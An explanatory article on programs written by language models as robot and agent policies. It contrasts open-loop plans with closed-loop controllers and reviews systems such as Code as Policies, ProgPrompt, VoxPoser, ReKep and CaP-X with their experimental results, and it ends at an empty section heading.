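# Programs written by language models as policies for robots and software agents

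## Plans, controllers and where feedback enters

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text and writes computer code well. Since about 2022, researchers have given these models a task in ordinary words, such as "put the apple in the sink", along with a list of functions for sensing and moving, and the model writes a program that does the task. The program may drive a robot arm, play a video game or operate office software. Code as Policies, a robot system from 2022, was an early example. By late 2026, coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct code over many steps, were producing robot programs that ran with no further calls to the model.

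A program written by a language model to run a robot or software agent can be a plan or a controller. A plan is worked out in advance, and the machine carries it out whatever happens. A controller keeps taking measurements while it acts and adjusts its actions in response. The two may behave identically as long as nothing unexpected happens. If an apple rolls away, a gripper slips or a web page loads late, the plan fails but the controller may recover.

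An *action* is a single command to the machine, such as to close the gripper, click a button or drive forward for a tenth of a second. An *observation* is what the sensors or software return, such as a camera image, a distance or the text of a web page. It usually doesn't include the full state of the world, since a camera can't show what is behind a box. A *policy* is a rule that determines the next action from the observations so far.

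*Open loop* and *closed loop* are terms from control engineering. According to a textbook published by Pearson, a closed-loop controller measures the quantity it controls and uses the measurement to compute its action, and an open-loop controller does not. A boiler on a timer is open-loop because it heats for an hour whether the house is cold or warm. A thermostat is closed-loop because it turns the heating on or off based on the measured temperature. Teaching material from Caltech explains that two systems form a closed loop when each influences the other in a cycle, and that breaking the connection opens the loop.

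### Four kinds of program

Suppose a cart on a straight track can either stand still or move at 10 cm per second, and its target is 100 cm from the start. Two seconds into the run, when the cart is at 20 cm, someone moves the target to 110 cm.

The simplest program for the job is a *fixed sequence*, or open-loop plan, which is a list of actions set before the run that no later observation can change. Here the list is "drive for ten seconds, stop". The cart stops at 100 cm, 10 cm short of the target, and would have stopped there even if the target had been moved.

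A *sense-once program* takes a reading at the start, computes its actions from that reading and does not look again.

```
target = read_target()          # 100
drive(seconds = target / 10)    # 10 seconds
stop()
```

This cart also stops at 100 cm. On this run the program looks the same as the fixed sequence, but if the target had been at 80 cm from the start, the program would have driven the cart for eight seconds instead of ten. The same structure appears in a robot arm that photographs a table, computes a grasp from the photograph and then reaches.

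A *plan with branches* includes new observations at times its author chose beforehand, and a prepared continuation for each result. Suppose the cart drives for five seconds and then reads the target's position. If the reading is 110, it drives for six more seconds; otherwise, it drives for five. At five seconds the cart is at 50 cm and the reading is 110, so the cart goes on to stop on the target at 110 cm. This success depends partly on luck. If the cart had taken its reading at one second instead, the reading would have been 100 and the cart would have stopped short. The plan would also have failed if the target had been pushed to 120 cm, because neither branch takes the cart that far.

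The fourth kind is a *closed-loop program*, which keeps reading observations while it acts and adjusts its next action in response. It also has memory.

```
driven = 0
while driven < read_target():
    drive(seconds = 0.1)        # 1 cm
    driven = driven + 1
stop()
```

The program reads the target ten times a second. For the first two seconds it compares the distance driven with 100 cm, and after that with 110 cm. At ten seconds the count is 100, still below the reading, so the cart continues and stops at 110 cm after eleven seconds. The sensor in this example reports only where the target is, so the program has to track how far the cart has come, using the variable `driven` as memory.

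A loop in the code doesn't prove that a program uses feedback. This program uses feedback because it calls `read_target()` inside the loop. Moving that call above the loop and storing the result would make it a sense-once program. It would still loop a hundred times, and the cart would stop at 100 cm.

Two further runs distinguish the cases. In one, the push comes at seven seconds, and in the other, the target stays at 80 cm.

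| Program | Target moves from 100 to 110 cm at 2 s | Target moves from 100 to 110 cm at 7 s | Target at 80 cm throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | stops at 100 | stops at 100 | stops at 100 |
| Sense-once program | stops at 100 | stops at 100 | stops at 80 |
| Plan with branches (one look, at 5 s) | stops at 110 | stops at 100 | stops at 100 |
| Closed-loop program | stops at 110 | stops at 110 | stops at 80 |

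### A formula for a policy with memory

All four programs fit one formula:

$$(a_t, m_{t+1}) = P(o_t, m_t)$$

At each step $t$, counted from 0, the program $P$ takes in the observation $o_t$ and the memory $m_t$ it carries into that step. It returns the action $a_t$ and the memory $m_{t+1}$ for the next step. The machine acts, a new observation arrives, and $P$ runs again. For the closed-loop cart, a step lasts a tenth of a second. At step 30, the observation is 110 and the memory is 30, so $P$ returns "drive" and 31. At step 110, the observation and the memory are equal, so $P$ returns "stop".

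In the fixed sequence, the memory is only a step counter, and $P$ looks up the entry for that step and ignores $o_t$. The sense-once program copies $o_0$ into memory and ignores every later observation. The branching plan uses $o_t$ only at step 50, while the closed-loop program uses it at every step.

*Learning and Transferring Closed-Loop Robot Software* (Kuroki, Kawaharazuka and Tang, 2026) uses this formula to specify what a coding agent has to deliver, writing $h$ for the memory and adding a symbol $q$ for the task. The memory holds information such as the current phase of a manipulation. It is reset at the start of each trial, and the program receives a new observation after every action. Storing the phase is useful because the image of a robot hand about to grasp a mug can look nearly the same as the image just after the hand has released it, although the right next actions are opposite.

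*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) makes an older, general argument for memory, using the example of a robot finding its way through an office building where many corridors look alike. If the robot's policy depends only on the latest observation, it does the same thing in every place that looks the same and can circle forever. Adding some randomness to its choice of action helps a little. To do really well, the robot has to remember what it did and saw, so that it can use that history to tell similar corridors apart.

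### Three places where feedback can enter

So far the cart has travelled at exactly 10 cm per second on command. Real motors slow down on a slope or when the battery is weak. If the track tilts and the cart travels at only 8 cm per second, the fixed sequence leaves the cart at 80 cm.

The usual remedy is to put feedback inside a *primitive*, one of the ready-made functions that the program may call. For example, `drive` can use a motor controller that measures wheel speed many times a second and adds power when it falls below 10 cm per second. The fixed sequence then ends at 100 cm on the slope as well. The program has not changed, and its code may not show the correction. The correction does not help with a moving target, because the controller measures only wheel speed.

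The generated program is one level up, and the cart's `while` loop is at this level. The program can use feedback about anything it has a function to sense, as fast as those functions return.

At the top level, the *harness*, the software that connects a language model to a robot or computer, can send the model a new picture during the task and prompt it for the next step. The model is then in the loop. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "closed-loop" for this arrangement. A closed-loop planner makes at least one further plan after the first, using updated information, while an open-loop planner makes only the first. The paper calls the number of actions between consecutive plans the *control horizon*. Most of the systems it surveys replan either after every action or only when an action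 fails.

Under that definition, a language model that writes the cart's `while` loop once and is not called again is an open-loop planner, even though the loop it writes is a closed-loop program. Both labels are correct, but they describe different levels of the system, and much confusion comes from applying one of them to the whole.

Feedback through the model can use far more information than a distance reading, but it is slow. Suppose the harness photographs the track at five seconds, with the cart at 50 cm and the target at 110 cm, and the model takes two seconds to reply. Based on that photograph, the correct reply is "drive for six more seconds". If the cart keeps rolling during the call, it is at 70 cm when the reply arrives, and it stops at 130 cm. The harness can halt the cart during each call, but this makes the run jerky and much longer. Steering through the model can also take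 many calls. Kuroki and colleagues' finished programs ran without any model calls, but when they let a model steer a simulated robot directly, through short bursts of actions, it needed 52.6 calls per trial on average.

Because the levels are separate, the same machine can be open-loop at one level and closed-loop at another. The fixed sequence on top of a motor controller is open-loop at the upper level and closed-loop at the lower one. The reverse also occurs when a model inspects the table after every grasp to choose the next one, but each grasp is a fixed motion towards a point computed beforehand. If the cup slides during the reach, the gripper misses it, and nothing corrects the error until the model receives the next picture.

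Even within one level, a program can be closed-loop for one quantity and open-loop for another. The closed-loop cart program reads the target's position continually but infers the cart's own position by counting, so it is open-loop with respect to the cart's position. If the wheels slip so that each nominal centimetre yields only 0.9 cm of travel, the program stops when the count reaches 110, with the cart at 99 cm. The motor controller does not correct this error, since the wheels are turning at the right speed. A sensor for the cart's position would close this loop as well.

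### What planning research had worked out before language models

Researchers in robot planning debated much of this in the 1980s and 1990s. Classical planners took one starting state and one goal and returned a sequence of actions. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, objected that a robot that follows a plan without checking its effects is not reactive, but accepted this for simple tasks in carefully engineered surroundings. McDermott (1992), in *Transformational Planning of Reactive Behavior*, wrote that such open-loop control is feasible only when the controller has an excellent model of the world. The fixed sequence works well on a track where nobody touches the target and the motor keeps its speed.

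In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) gave the planner only a goal condition, with no starting state. The planner therefore could not plan for a single course of events, and had to specify a reaction for each situation it anticipated. The environment's behavior during the run determined which reactions the robot carried out. In this sense, Schoppers wrote, one universal plan "compactly represents every classical plan". In the doctoral thesis that followed, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, Schoppers (1989) noted that such plans are closely related to the programs that control industrial processes.

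In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg argued that most universal plans cannot be represented compactly. He treated a universal plan as a table with one row per situation. A robot with $n$ yes-or-no sensors can face $2^n$ situations, which is about a million for twenty sensors and about a billion for thirty. If it has $a$ basic actions, each of which it may or may not take, there are $(2^a)^{2^n}$ different universal plans. But $g$ logic gates can form at most $16^g(g+n)^{2g+a}$ different circuits. To have a circuit for every plan, $g$ has to grow roughly as fast as $2^n$, so the circuit for a typical plan is far too big to build.

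Ginsberg also used an everyday example from Schoppers, in which a baby wanders about knocking over the blocks that a robot is stacking. A person whose first block kept moving would eventually try something else. They might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom, depending on details such as whose baby it is. Ginsberg concluded that an agent has to do some thinking during the run. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, answered that stored reactions use more memory but allow faster responses, and that the gain in speed justifies some extra memory.

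The counting argument is sound, but it concerns the average over all possible tables, and most of those have no pattern, so neighbouring situations require unrelated actions. The cart's rule is short because its task has a pattern. Comparing the distance driven with the target reading covers every position the target could take, where a table would need a row for each. Ginsberg granted that a plan could in principle need far fewer gates than the average, and did not dispute that an agent can prepare for the reasonably likely contingencies. The baby is the harder objection, since no simple comparison covers it. Ginsberg discussed a proposal to let some entries in the table read "invoke the planner", which is close to what a harness does when it calls a language model after a program has failed.

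Nilsson's *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (1994) describes a compact way to write such policies. A teleo-reactive program is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The robot scans the list from the top and performs the action of the first rule whose condition holds. Nilsson's program for driving to a location has three rules, in this order: the robot does nothing if it is at the location, moves if it is facing the location, and otherwise rotates. If the location changes during the run, the robot turns to follow it. On the straight track, the cart would need only the first two rules and would stop at 110 cm.

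"Move" in these rules means "keep moving", not "move forward one metre". Nilsson called such actions durative: they last exactly as long as their rule remains the first true one. In ordinary programming, a program that calls another waits until the called one has finished. A generated program that calls a primitive such as `drive_to(100)` also waits, so it can't react if the target moves during the call. Reading the target before each call in a loop only partly solves this. If the target moves from 100 cm to 110 cm, the cart reaches 100, the program reads 110, and a second call covers the rest. But if the target moves towards the cart, to 60 cm, the cart runs past it to 100 before the program takes another reading. Nilsson's remedy was to keep evaluating every condition at every level of the hierarchy, so that a higher rule can redirect the robot in the middle of a lower one. This assumes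 that computing is fast compared with events in the world.

McDermott wrote robot plans in a full programming language, with variables, loops, parallel processes and interrupts. While the robot ran one version of its program in a simulated grid world, a planner predicted what might happen, edited the code and swapped the improved version into the controller.

Kaelbling and colleagues give the clearest account of how plans turn into programs. A fixed sequence of actions is enough when the starting state is known and the effect of every action is certain. When effects are uncertain, the best plan for a limited number of steps may need branches, and takes the form of a *policy tree*. The top node names the first action, and each possible observation leads to a node that names the next one. Trees grow quickly, and with two possible observations per step, a ten-step tree has 1,023 nodes. A task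 with no fixed end needs loops, so the plan becomes a graph whose arrows may lead back to earlier nodes. The robot takes the action at its current node, receives an observation and follows the matching arrow. This kind of plan is a *finite-state controller*, and its only memory is the current node.

One example is a game with two doors, a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the reward door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After hearing the tiger once on the left, a player who opens the right-hand door can expect $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$ points, so it is better to listen again. After a second report from the left, the probability that the tiger is there rises to about 97%, and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7. Over an unlimited run, with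 later rewards counting for slightly less, the best policy is to listen until one side is two reports ahead, open the other door, and repeat. The controller needs only a small running count instead of a full decision tree. If listening is only 65% reliable, the lead has to be five, so the controller needs more memory.

For some tasks no finite graph is enough, because the best behaviour requires counting without limit. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore remarked that "in the limit, a plan is actually a program". Their exact method for finding plans became impractical at around fifteen states and fifteen observations. With approximations they reached a corridor problem of 89 states, but a robot in a kitchen faces vastly more.

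## Getting a language model to write a program that senses while it acts

A language model learns from a large amount of human code and writes a robot program by continuing the text in its prompt. Unlike exact planning methods, it does not search for a plan. This process does not guarantee that the program is correct or that it senses its environment more than once.

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) developed the basic method at Google in *Code as Policies*. Two robot systems from earlier that year, SayCan and Inner Monologue, had used language models to choose among ready-made skills such as "pick up the can". SayCan combines the model's preference for a skill with a learned estimate of whether the robot can carry it out. Inner Monologue sends the language model reports from success detectors and vision models so that it can change the plan, but only between skills. Liang and colleagues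 wanted language to affect the motion itself. A robot with a skill for "put the apple down on the orange" needs a new one for "put the apple down when you see the orange", because it has to test the new condition while its arm is moving.

*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents built around code, still separates the two approaches, classifying SayCan under skill selection and Code as Policies under programs that serve as policies. The difference is smaller than this suggests, since Code as Policies programs also call ready-made functions for grasping and placing.

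### From an instruction to a running program

The prompt contains *hints*, which are import lines naming the functions the program may call, and *examples*, which pair an instruction, written as a comment, with code that carries it out. One of the tabletop prompts, only a few lines long, imports `get_pos`, which returns an object's position, and `put_first_on_second`, which picks up one object and sets it down on another object or at a given point. It then gives two examples. One puts a gray block on a gray bowl, and the other moves a purple bowl left by subtracting 30 cm from its horizontal coordinate.

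The new instruction goes at the end of the prompt as another comment, and the model writes the code that should come next. Liang and colleagues used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, and set it to always return its most likely answer. Even small flaws in the examples, such as a bug or a variable name that refers to different kinds of objects in different examples, tend to produce bugs in the output. The harness appends each instruction and its code to the prompt so that a person can later say "undo the last action".

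Before running the program, the harness checks that it has no import statements, no names beginning with two underscores, and no calls to `exec` or `eval`, the Python functions that run text as code. These checks limit what the program can access on the computer, but they do not cover the robot's motion. The harness then runs the program by passing its text to `exec` with two dictionaries. One holds every function the program may call. The other starts empty and collects the variables and functions the program defines.

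A program may call a function that does not exist yet. The harness parses the code into a syntax tree, finds the missing functions and prompts the model to write them. It then checks each new function for further missing functions, and follows each chain to its end before starting the next. Liang and colleagues call this *hierarchical code generation*. In one example, the instruction concerns blocks with an area above 0.2, and the code calls a missing function that filters objects by area. When the model writes that function, it includes a call to `get_obj_bbox_area`, which is also missing. The model then writes `get_obj_bbox_area` to multiply width by height, using the corners returned by the robot's existing `get_obj_bbox_xyxy` function. The prompt did not explain what `get_obj_bbox_xyxy` returns, so the model had to infer the format from the letters "xyxy".

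### The programs line by line

For the instruction "move rightwards until you see the apple", the paper gives this program:

```
while not detect_object("apple"):
    robot.set_velocity(x=0, y=0.1, z=0)
```

The first line runs an object detector on what the robot currently sees. If there is no apple, the second line sets a rightward speed of 0.1, and Python goes back to the first line, which runs the detector again. This makes the program closed-loop, like the cart's. A companion program for "if you see an orange, move backwards" has `if` in place of `while`, so it runs the detector once and takes one of two branches. When the next instruction is to do the same "but faster, to the left, and with a banana", the model keeps the loop and changes the speed to −0.2.

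Setting a speed is a durative action in Nilsson's sense, but no line in the program sets the speed back to zero. The program ends once the apple appears, and whether the robot then stops depends on how `set_velocity` works. If there is no apple, the loop never ends.

Another instruction asks the robot to move a red block to the right, 5 cm at a time, for as long as it is to the left of a blue bowl:

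```
while get_pos('red block')[0] < get_pos('blue bowl')[0]:   # compare left-right positions
    target_pos = get_pos('red block') + [0.05, 0]          # a point 5 cm further right
    put_first_on_second('red block', target_pos)           # one full pick and place
```

If the block starts at 20 cm and the bowl is at 32 cm, the program moves the block to 25, 30 and 35 cm, and the loop ends. If someone pushes the bowl to 42 cm after the second move, the program keeps going and leaves the block at 45 cm. If a grasp fails, the program reads the block's unchanged position on the next pass and tries again. Neither example in the prompt contains a loop, so the model supplied this one from its general knowledge of code. The feedback is coarse, though, because the program reads the positions only between placements.

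By comparison, when told to "move the red block a bit to the right", the model writes a program that senses only once. It reads the block's position, adds 10 cm and calls the pick-and-place function. Both programs use the same functions, and the model wrote a controller for the earlier instruction only because it contained the word "while".

Many programs sense while they act in some steps but not in others. Liang and colleagues contrast their approach with SayCan and Inner Monologue using the instruction "move the coke can a bit to the right". A skill-based plan would be to pick up the can, move a bit right and place it, which works only if the robot already has a skill for moving things a bit to the right. The generated program instead moves the gripper towards the can until a sensing function detects the can between its fingers. It then closes the gripper, reads the gripper's position,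 moves it 10 cm to the side and opens it. The program checks for the can only during the approach, so if the can slips out after the gripper closes, the program still moves the empty gripper to the side and opens it.

A running program may also call the language model without appearing to. One program moves the left-most block for as long as that block is the red one, and it finds the block with `parse_obj('the left most block')`. This function sends a second prompt to the model, which returns a few lines of code that compare the blocks' positions. The program calls the function, and therefore the model, again after every move. The project page for *Code as Policies* confirms this and attributes most of the long pauses in its videos to waiting for OpenAI's servers. The repeated calls add little, because the model should return the same code for the same objects and request, and only the positions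 that the code reads will have changed. The harness could save the first reply and run it again, as a later system did.

### Two controllers without a loop

The appendix of the paper contains two generated functions that are much closer to textbook control. In the cart-pole task, a simulated cart carries a pole on a hinge, and the controller pushes the cart left or right at each step to keep the pole up. Liang and colleagues gave the model only a function header and a comment on what the output means. The model wrote a proportional-derivative controller, which reacts to an error and to how fast the error is changing:

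$$u = k_p\,\theta + k_d\,\dot\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the pole's angle from vertical, $\dot\theta$ is its rate of change, and the model set both constants to 1. The function pushes the cart left if $u$ is negative and right otherwise. If the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right but is swinging back at 0.2 radians per second, then $u = 0.05 - 0.2 = -0.15$. The function therefore pushes the cart left, which slows the swing before the pole reaches the vertical.

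This function has no `while` loop and no memory, but it is still closed-loop because the simulator calls it at every step with new measurements. It is open-loop with respect to the cart's position and speed, which it receives but never uses, so nothing brings the cart back if it drifts along the track. The function works only when the pole starts near upright.

The other function moves the hand of a simulated robot arm towards a goal by *impedance control*, which makes the arm behave as if a spring pulled the hand and a damper resisted its motion:

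$$\tau = J^{\top}\big(K(x_{\text{goal}} - x) - D\,\dot x\big)$$

The position of the hand is $x$ and its velocity is $\dot x$. The matrix $K$ sets the stiffness of the spring, $D$ sets the damping, and $J^{\top}$ converts the resulting force at the hand into torques $\tau$ at the joints. Along one axis, a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre pulls a hand 10 cm from its goal with a force of 10 newtons. If the hand is approaching at 0.3 metres per second and the damping is 20, the damper pushes back with 6 newtons, leaving a net pull of 4 newtons. The generated version ignores gravity, but it did control the simulated arm.

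Both functions needed careful headers. Without the words "PD control" and a note on the expected output, the model could write code that looked reasonable but did not fit the simulator, such as code that returned a continuous force when the simulator expected left or right. The constants of 1 worked on the cart-pole because the task is easy. The system could not use the results of a run to tune them, whereas later systems do this by revising the program. The paper demonstrates both controllers but gives no success rate for either.

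### What the experiments measured

Liang and colleagues made RoboCodeGen, a set of 37 problems, to measure how well models write robot code. Each problem gives the header of a function that a robot programmer might need, such as one that spaces points along a line or computes a proportional-derivative command, and the model's code must pass human-written tests. The largest Codex model passed 81% of the problems (30) when it wrote each solution in one piece ("flat") and 95% (35) with hierarchical generation. A smaller Codex model improved only from 54% to 57%, so the method helps little unless a model already writes code fairly well.

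Hierarchical generation scores 53.0% on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 general programming problems, compared with 50.6% for flat generation with a comparable prompt. The paper's main table shows a larger gap because its figure for flat generation, 45.7%, comes from a model with no example prompt. Only 6.5% of the problems led the model to call a function it had not yet written.

In a third test, the model had to identify an object or a point from a spatial description, such as the block closest to the blue bowl. It was right 35% of the time when it answered directly, 58% when it reasoned step by step in words, and 98% when it wrote code. This is good evidence for calculating geometry in code, though none of the three tests involves a robot that moves.

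The main robot experiment used a simulated arm with coloured blocks and bowls, and ran 50 episodes of each of 14 task templates. Eight were "long-horizon" tasks with several steps, such as putting all the blocks in bowls of matching colours. The other six were "spatial-geometric" tasks, such as laying the blocks in a diagonal line. Liang and colleagues compared their programs with CLIPort, a neural network trained on 30,000 demonstrations, and with a language model that planned in ordinary words. "New" below means the instruction, or details such as colours and directions, had not appeared in the training data or the prompt.

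| Instructions and details | Tasks | CLIPort | Planner in words | Code as Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both familiar | Long-horizon | 78.8% | 86.4% | 97.2% |
| Both familiar | Spatial-geometric | 97.3% | n/a | 89.3% |
| New details | Long-horizon | 36.8% | 88.0% | 97.6% |
| New details | Spatial-geometric | 0% | n/a | 73.3% |
| Both new | Long-horizon | 0% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Both new | Spatial-geometric | 1.3% | n/a | 62.0% |

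The programs handled new wording far better than the trained network did, a striking result for 2022, but the evaluation barely tested their use of feedback. None of the 14 templates contains a "while" or an "until", and the evaluation describes no episodes in which somebody moved an object partway through. A program could get a perfect score by reading the positions once and then calling the scripted pick-and-place function. That function does use some feedback, because it lowers the gripper until it detects contact, but it was written by people rather than by the language model.

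CLIPort is the only method in the table that Liang and colleagues describe as a feedback policy. It keeps choosing actions and cannot detect when the task is done, so the simulator signaled when it had succeeded. When it had to run for ten actions without that signal, its score on the familiar long-horizon tasks dropped from 78.8% to 18.4%. A generated program can stop on its own because it expresses the instruction as a list or a loop condition.

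The evidence that the model can write such loops consists of demonstrations on real robots. An arm waited until it saw an egg and then put it on a green plate. A mobile robot had to drive in a square around a barstool, checking for a banana at each step. Liang and colleagues published videos and code for such tasks but no success rates, explaining that open-ended commands are hard to score. Later benchmarks have measured such programs more thoroughly.

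*VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), whose first author had also worked on Code as Policies, tested this more directly a year later. It ran a variant of Code as Policies on a real arm, with simple primitives such as moving to a pose and opening the gripper. Over five tasks with ten trials each, the variant succeeded in 12 of 50 trials when nobody interfered and in none of 50 when the experimenters disturbed the scene, for example by moving the target or reopening a drawer the robot had closed. On setting a table, it went from seven successes in ten to none. The test is small, and the researchers who ran it were presenting a rival method. It is also more relevant to chains of blocking primitives than to programs with a loop like the one for the red block. Still, the result is consistent with the view that most of these programs sense once and then act.

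### Assertions, value maps and constraints

A programmer can also ask the model for something other than a loop. Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022), in *ProgPrompt*, had it write household plans with *assertions*, which are conditions that should hold before the next action. The plan for putting salmon in a microwave begins like this:

```
assert('close' to 'salmon')
    else: find('salmon')
grab('salmon')
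```

If the robot is not close to the salmon, it first goes to find the salmon. Later, the plan checks that the microwave is open before the robot puts the fish in. To evaluate an assertion, the harness takes the relevant facts from the simulator and asks the language model whether the condition holds. The model is therefore used while the plan runs, but it can only answer yes or no, and the plan does not change. In terms of the cart example, this is a plan with branches. After `find`, the plan does not check again whether the robot is close to the salmon.

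In the journal version of *PROGPROMPT*, Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of the assertions. Across ten tasks run five times each, GPT-3's programs succeeded in 17 of 50 runs (34%) with assertions and 14 (28%) without. When the explanatory comments were also removed from the prompt, the success rates were 30% with assertions and 18% without. Because the simulator is deterministic, assertions there mostly catch steps that the plan left out, such as walking to the fridge, and seldom catch unexpected events. Microwaving salmon failed in all five runs, perhaps partly because the scoring accepted only one final arrangement of the kitchen and would fail a robot that left the cooked fish on the wrong surface.

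Singh and colleagues left the assertions out of their tests on a real arm because they could not reliably track the state of the scene. Seven of nine runs succeeded, and one of the two failures was a gripper failure, the kind of event an assertion could catch. They state that "plan generation is open-loop" in their method.

VoxPoser takes the motion out of the generated code altogether. Given "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase", the model writes code that calls an object detector to find the handle and the vase. The code then fills in a *value map*, a three-dimensional grid with 100 cells along each side, with high values at the handle and low values around the vase. A motion planner searches for a good path through the grid. The task part of its cost is

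$$F_{\text{task}} = -\sum_j V(p_j)$$

where $V(p_j)$ is the value of the cell that the gripper passes through at step $j$, so a path through high values costs less. The robot moves to the first point on the path, and the planner then computes a new path from the latest observation, five times a second.

The harness only has to call the language model once per sub-task because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the right code stays the same throughout. It saves that code and reuses it with new observations. If someone moves the vase, the saved code lowers the values in a different part of the grid, and the planner steers around the vase's new position. On the same five tasks, VoxPoser succeeded in 44 of 50 trials without disturbance and 35 of 50 with it, compared with 12 and 0 for the Code as Policies variant.

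So the planner closes the feedback loop. The generated code contains no instruction to repeat anything and would not move the robot without the planner, but in every cycle it turns the new observation into a new map. The policy here is the code and the planner together, and neither would work as a controller alone.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReKep*, continued along this line with *constraints*. Vision models first propose numbered points on the objects in view, for example on a teapot's handle, its spout and the rim of a cup. The model GPT-4o receives the picture with the numbers on it, divides the task into stages and writes short Python functions for each stage. A function takes the positions of the points and returns a number, and zero or less means that the constraint holds. To ask that the spout be within 1 cm of a spot 10 cm above the cup, a function could compute

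$$f(k) = \lVert k_{\text{spout}} - (k_{\text{cup}} + h) \rVert - 1\ \text{cm}$$

with $h$ standing for 10 cm straight up. If the spout is 4 cm from that spot, $f$ is 3 and the constraint fails. *Sub-goal constraints* like this one have to hold at the end of a stage. *Path constraints*, such as keeping the teapot upright while carrying it, have to hold throughout.

The functions have no memory and give no orders. A general-purpose solver from SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, looks for a gripper pose $e$ that satisfies them at the lowest cost:

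$$\min_{e}\ \lambda(e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(k) \le 0 \ \text{for every sub-goal constraint } f$$

The term $\lambda$ adds up penalties for things like collisions and poses out of the arm's reach. Solving a similar problem gives the path to that pose. The first solution takes about a second. After that, the solver updates its previous solution about ten times a second, while a camera system tracks the points about twenty times a second. To predict the effect of a movement, the solver assumes that points on a grasped object move with the gripper and that everything else stays still. This assumption is often false, but it only has to be roughly true for a tenth of a second.

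ReKep can also recover from larger disturbances. In every cycle the harness checks the current stage's path constraints. If any constraint no longer holds, the harness goes back through the earlier stages until it reaches a stage whose path constraints hold. If someone takes the cup out of the gripper, for example, the robot can go back and grasp it again. This rule is hand-written and applies to any task, so the model doesn't have to generate it.

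Across seven real tasks with ten trials each, ReKep succeeded in 31 of 70 trials and VoxPoser in 7. When the experimenters moved objects during three of the tasks, ReKep succeeded in 8 of 30 trials and VoxPoser in 2. VoxPoser's success rate was 10% on the seven tasks but 88% in its own paper, because these figures depend heavily on the tasks, and pouring tea and folding clothes are harder than closing a drawer.

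Huang and colleagues also replaced the automatically generated constraints with ones that people had specified, and kept the rest of the system. Successes rose from 31 to 48 without disturbance and from 8 to 14 with it. A fast loop thus does not make up for a wrong constraint, because the solver keeps optimizing for the wrong goal. Even with the human-specified constraints, the robot failed more than half of the disturbed trials. In the undisturbed trials, tracking was the largest source of error, since the camera often loses track of a point when a hand or an object blocks its view.

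ReKep is a closed-loop controller within each stage, but the list of stages is fixed once GPT-4o has written it. The harness can move backwards and forwards along the list, but it cannot add a stage, such as clearing away a plate that someone has put over the cup. Adding one would take another call to GPT-4o, and Huang and colleagues note that calling it often enough to replan this way would need too much computing.

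## Choosing what the program may sense and do

A generated program can react only to what its functions return, and it can move the robot only in the ways they allow. In the *Code as Policies* program that moved a red block past a bowl, the model wrote the loop and the comparison, but people had written the code that found, grasped and placed the block. When such a system succeeds, the success may be due to the model or to the people who designed the functions. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two by giving the same models the same tasks with more or less ready-made help.

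### One call and the code behind it

CaP-X calls a function *high-level* if people built it by combining several steps, and *low-level* if it performs just one of those steps. With high-level functions, a program that grasps a red cube can be four lines long:

```
pos, rot = sample_grasp_pose("red cube")
open_gripper()
goto_pose(pos, rot, z_approach=0.1)
close_gripper()
```

The first line returns a position and an orientation for the gripper, and `goto_pose` brings the gripper there from 10 cm away. With low-level functions, the model has to write something like this:

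```
cam = get_observation()["robot0_robotview"]
rgb = cam["images"]["rgb"]                           # colour picture
depth = cam["images"]["depth"]                       # distance at each pixel
masks = segment_sam3_text_prompt(rgb, "red cube")
mask = max(masks, key=lambda m: m["score"])["mask"]
grasps, scores = plan_grasp(depth, cam["intrinsics"], mask)
grasp = cam["pose_mat"] @ grasps[scores.argmax()]    # camera to world
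pos, rot = split_pose(grasp)                         # the model writes this too
open_gripper()
move_to_joints(solve_ik(pos + [0, 0, 0.1], rot))     # 10 cm above
move_to_joints(solve_ik(pos, rot))
close_gripper()
```

The first step after taking the picture is *segmentation*. SAM 3, a vision model that accepts a text prompt, marks the pixels that belong to the red cube. It may return several candidates, so the program keeps the one with the highest score.

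Pixels then have to become positions in space, which is what the depth image is for. If a pixel lies in column $u$ and the surface it shows is at depth $z$, its sideways distance from the camera's axis is

$$x = \frac{(u - c_x)\,z}{f_x}$$

where $c_x$ is the column at the centre of the image and $f_x$ is the focal length in pixels. With a centre column of 320 and a focal length of 600, a cube seen in column 440 at a depth of half a metre is 10 cm to the right of the axis. The grasp planner does this conversion internally, but a program that checks whether the cube has left the table has to do it itself.

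`plan_grasp` runs Contact-GraspNet, a neural network that proposes many *grasp poses* (positions and orientations for the gripper), each with a confidence score. These poses are relative to the camera, so the program multiplies the chosen one by the matrix `pose_mat` to get world coordinates. Then `solve_ik` calculates the angles of the arm's seven joints that put the gripper in that pose, which is called *inverse kinematics*, and `move_to_joints` moves the joints to those angles.

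The longer program leaves more room for mistakes but also allows more choices. In one trial, the model's code accepted only grasps within 60 degrees of straight down, and fell back on the highest-scoring grasp if none qualified. A program that relies on `sample_grasp_pose` can't choose this way because the function returns a single pose. Another program, written to wipe up a brown spill, used a second vision model to locate a point on the spill, then segmented the image around that point. If that failed, it searched for a "stain" and then for "brown liquid".

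Whether a function counts as low-level or high-level depends on the paper. *PhysCaP* (2026) lists `goto_pose` and a function that returns an object's pose among its low-level functions, while CaP-X classes similar calls as high-level. Even the low-level functions in CaP-X are much more abstract than motor control. `move_to_joints` blocks the program until the motion is over. `close_gripper` commands the fingers to close, waits for 30 simulation steps and returns nothing, whether or not the cube is between them. A model that gets these functions has to handle much of the perception and geometry, but almost none of the fast feedback.

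### Removing the ready-made functions

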